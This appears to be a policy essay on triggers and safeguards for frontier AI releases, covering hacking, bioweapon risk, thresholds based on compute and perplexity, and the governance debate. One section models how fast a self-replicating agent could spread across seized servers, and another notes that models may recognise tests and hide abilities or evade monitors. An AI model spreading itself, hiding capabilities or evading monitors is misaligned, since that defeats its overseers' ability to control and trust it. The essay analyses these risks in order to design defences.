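A hospital with backups and a well-divided network can often contain a break-in. But the combined effect of many attacks becomes uncontainable if attackers hit organisations faster than they can recover, or if they release a worm that spreads as fast as Slammer did.

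Open-weight models have recently been only months behind closed ones at hacking, so permanently withholding a model that is good at hacking would achieve little. Staged access makes more sense, with defenders using the model first and the developer publishing the weights once a stated share of important systems has installed the resulting patches. That condition would be more useful than a fixed delay like the one Z.AI chose for GLM-5.3.

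### Help with dangerous biology

If a model helps people make a contagious virus, whether the harm can be contained depends largely on the virus. Health services could probably contain one that spreads like SARS, but they would be much less likely to contain a new virus that spreads before symptoms appear and has no vaccine.

Suppose health services detect such a virus at 100 cases and cases double every three days. Without a response, the outbreak would reach a million cases in about 40 days. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took almost eleven months to develop and approve. To keep the outbreak below a million cases for that long, health services would have to slow it until cases doubled only about every 25 days, and they would still have to vaccinate people afterwards.

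This is the strongest case for not publishing weights, even though the evidence that models help novices in the laboratory is weak. A mistaken release could leave the world waiting most of a year for a remedy. The case would weaken if DNA synthesis companies screened every order or vaccines took weeks to make, so whoever decides to withhold weights should name the defences that would change that decision.

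### A self-replicating agent

An agent that pays for its own servers might spread slowly. If its copies double every two weeks, one copy becomes 10,000 in about six months, which gives banks and hosting companies time to respond. If each copy instead takes over one suitable server a day, the same growth takes about 13 days. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, which would leave about three days to prepare and carry out a response. If each copy makes an average of ten more before it is shut down (R = 10), the response would have to prevent more than 90% of new copies to make their number fall.

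These figures hold only if the agent can find enough vulnerable servers with the right chips, which nobody has tested. Even 10,000 copies wouldn't necessarily cause severe harm, because the damage depends on what they do. A reasonable trigger would be a reproduction number above 1 in a realistic test against active defenders. If the model is hosted, the provider can end the spread by switching it off, so the main controls should be protecting the weights from theft and keeping the ability to shut the model down. An open-weight release would need much better evidence that the copies would die out.

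### A hosted model that generates deceptive content

If a hosted model produces convincing fake recordings, its provider can still withdraw the model, and banks can refund many victims of fraud. The damage also tends to build up over many small incidents, which gives the provider time to notice and correct it.

A deadline can make an otherwise adequate response too late. OpenAI took about five days to recognise and fully withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. If someone published a fake recording of a candidate two days before an election, a response that slow would come after the vote. But withholding the model would protect the election only if people couldn't make the same recording with public tools. Monitoring and faster responses around elections are easier to justify than a halt to development.

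### If-then commitments

A developer or regulator can turn these judgements into commitments in advance. In the Carnegie Endowment's basic version, a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards, and the developer will delay release or development until they are in place. People who disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

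The "if" condition has to be specific enough to test. In the Carnegie example, the condition is that the model could guide a malicious person to produce and release a catastrophic weapon with a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. This person would probably have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model meets the condition, the developer could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

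The Carnegie Endowment sees a case for banning open release at that point, but warns that a risk may justify better security for a closed model without justifying the loss of all the benefits of open weights. The eight properties help to separate these decisions:

| If | Then | Until |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen copy could enable severe harm | Strengthen security for the weights | Defences make a stolen copy much less dangerous |
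| A remedy exists but takes weeks or months to deploy, and attackers lack an adequate substitute | Stage access, with defenders first | A stated share of important systems is protected, or attackers get a substitute |
| A modified copy could enable severe harm faster than anyone could respond, and publication would add substantially to the risk | Don't publish the weights | Tests of the response show that it is fast enough |
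| The developer can't secure, monitor or shut down the model even during internal use | Halt further development | Outside reviewers accept evidence that it can |

The last column matters because a control without an end condition can stay in place after the reason for it is gone. An end condition also gives defenders a goal to work towards.

The same scheme should include controls on internal use. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The attack on Hugging Face supports this because it involved an unreleased model.

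METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, requires a company to stop frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting a full evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities. Before training a larger model, the company also has to argue that the model won't cross a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, and a third party has to approve the argument.

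### How early a trigger must fire

If stricter controls begin only when a model is already dangerous, thieves may take the weights before the developer has improved its security. METR's template therefore sets early thresholds on tests that are easy to run, well below the performance of human experts. When a model crosses one, the company starts more thorough testing. It repeats the full evaluation every six months, and whenever a model uses at least four times as much effective compute as the last one it evaluated. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computing.

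A rough formula for the margin is:

margin = g(t + s) + e

Here g is how quickly capability grows, t is the time between tests, s is the time needed to put safeguards in place, and e is how much the tests understate the model's ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can illustrate how large the margin should be. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 points in eight months, or about 1.25 points a month, and OpenAI's models rose from 127 to 149 in eleven months, or about 2 points a month. With six months between tests, three months to install safeguards and an assumed error of 5 points, the margin would be about 16 points at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one.

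Neither figure is a recommended threshold, because a general score only loosely tracks a dangerous skill. But the example shows how much a fixed margin depends on the speed of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it studied as in the two before. Progress also comes in jumps. The step from GPT-4o to its successor o1 was 15.5 points, more than nine months of growth at the slower rate. Developers therefore need to test during training as well as on set calendar dates.

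Open weights need a different calculation, because the developer has to account for whatever people later do with the released model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models predicted text equally well. Newer models still scored higher, with scores rising about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, mainly because post-training had improved. If the best open-weight models gained 2 points a month and people could apply the newer methods to an older release, the score that release could reach would rise by about 25 points in two years. This is a rough inference, since the newer methods may be expensive or work less well on an old model.

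### What the tests can miss

The ideal test of a dangerous ability would often be too dangerous to run. Researchers can't, for example, ask volunteers to release a real pathogen with a model's help. The Carnegie Endowment describes several substitutes, from laboratory work with harmless organisms to simple written questions. A human expert could also play the part of a future model and advise novices by text, which would show where advice helps most. Researchers could then turn those conversations into quick automated tests.

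The cheaper tests are useful mainly when a model fails them. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure probably can't guide someone through it. As models pass these tests, developers lose this evidence of safety. In February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes the same point about the industry, where companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on the risk.

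A rule that restricts any model whose danger nobody can rule out would then restrict every leading model. Such a strict rule may be right for publishing weights that could help someone make a contagious virus. For hacking, where remedies exist, it would treat very different models alike, so developers would have to base their decisions more on how quickly defenders can respond.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects models to recognise tests more often and the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, so he has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. Training a model directly on the dangerous task should make it harder for the model to hide an ability, but it doesn't rule out hidden abilities. Patching times, vaccine stocks and download records are more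 robust because they don't depend on how a model behaves during evaluation.

### The cost of false alarms

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that has memorised answers to similar questions but can't solve a new problem.

Suppose five of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it would flag 14 models, of which 9.5 would be safe. A lower threshold for flagging models might catch 98% of the dangerous ones but flag 30% of the safe ones. The developer would catch 0.4 more dangerous models per 100 and wrongly restrict 19 more safe ones.

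The cautious threshold is worth using if missing a dangerous model does more than about 48 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a safe one. That could easily be true when the risk is a pandemic, but it would be hard to defend when the risk is offensive text. The harm from wrongly restricting a safe model also depends on the control, since two extra weeks of testing do much less harm than never publishing the weights.

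False alarms can harm defenders too, as when safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests during its investigation. A restriction that slows defenders could make an effect harder to contain.

### Training compute as a simpler trigger

Measuring eight properties takes time, and companies may dispute the results. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is much easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so a compute trigger can apply before the model exists. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

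The weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that he warned a threshold based only on training compute could miss capable models. He said such a threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects this to cover more of its own models.

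backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes the later stages of training, and worries that smaller, unmonitored computing clusters could soon produce dangerous models. A reply there notes that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. Even so, a fixed threshold will need regular revision. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ about two years later.

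### Perplexity and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so better prediction lowers both.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities (losses) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, where the number of choices would be about two.

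He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The trigger for this if-then commitment doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous ability will appear next. This is an advantage because most tests in safety frameworks look for dangers that someone has already thought of.

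Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used:

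| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Developers could therefore treat a low loss as a reason for more testing, but not a high loss as evidence that a model is safe.

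His other objections concern incentives. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Ivanov's estimate also weakens the case for a limit, because if it holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

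Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so only the second would appear to have passed Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this particular problem.

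thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts many of these faults but still wants every leading developer to publish the figures, because changes within one family of models are informative. That seems right. Kaplan would add a measure of capability after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. His list is better suited to triggering a pause in development than to deciding whether to publish weights, since it doesn't include how quickly anyone could respond to misuse.

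### Monitoring before restricting

Another approach, which the NTIA recommended to the US government in July 2024, is to leave open weights unrestricted while the government watches for evidence of danger. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It wanted the government to collect evidence on specific risks, evaluate it against thresholds, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

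This was a reasonable position in 2024, when the benefits of open models were visible and researchers had hardly measured the marginal risk. But monitoring can't undo a mistaken release, so the approach works only if the indicators give enough warning before publication. Developers face the same problem of leaving enough margin.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA's report in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, encouraged open-weight models and gave CAISI a role in evaluating the security risks of frontier models. CAISI and AISI have since measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so governments now do some of the monitoring the NTIA wanted.

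Zhang observes that government bodies recognise restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when the evidence warrants it. The US order of June 2026 covered only hosted models, which their developer could still withdraw.

### Who decides

The chief executives of leading AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that the accord included independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to systems, and that the president planned a ten-person oversight board. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits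 on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders went further in November, calling on companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up.

Companies know their models best, but they profit from releasing them. The Carnegie Endowment expects voluntary commitments to be too weak in the long run and argues for outside auditors and regulation. It also accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause, which would let a company drop its limits if a less careful competitor were close to overtaking it. Such a clause makes it easier for companies to sign up, but it could free all of them from their limits when competition is most intense.

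Kaplan's proposal to place outside auditors inside the companies would help verify measurements that nobody else can check, such as a model's capabilities and the security of its weights. Whoever makes the decision would also need evidence from network operators and health agencies, because the auditors couldn't establish how soon a hospital would patch its systems or how long a vaccine would take.
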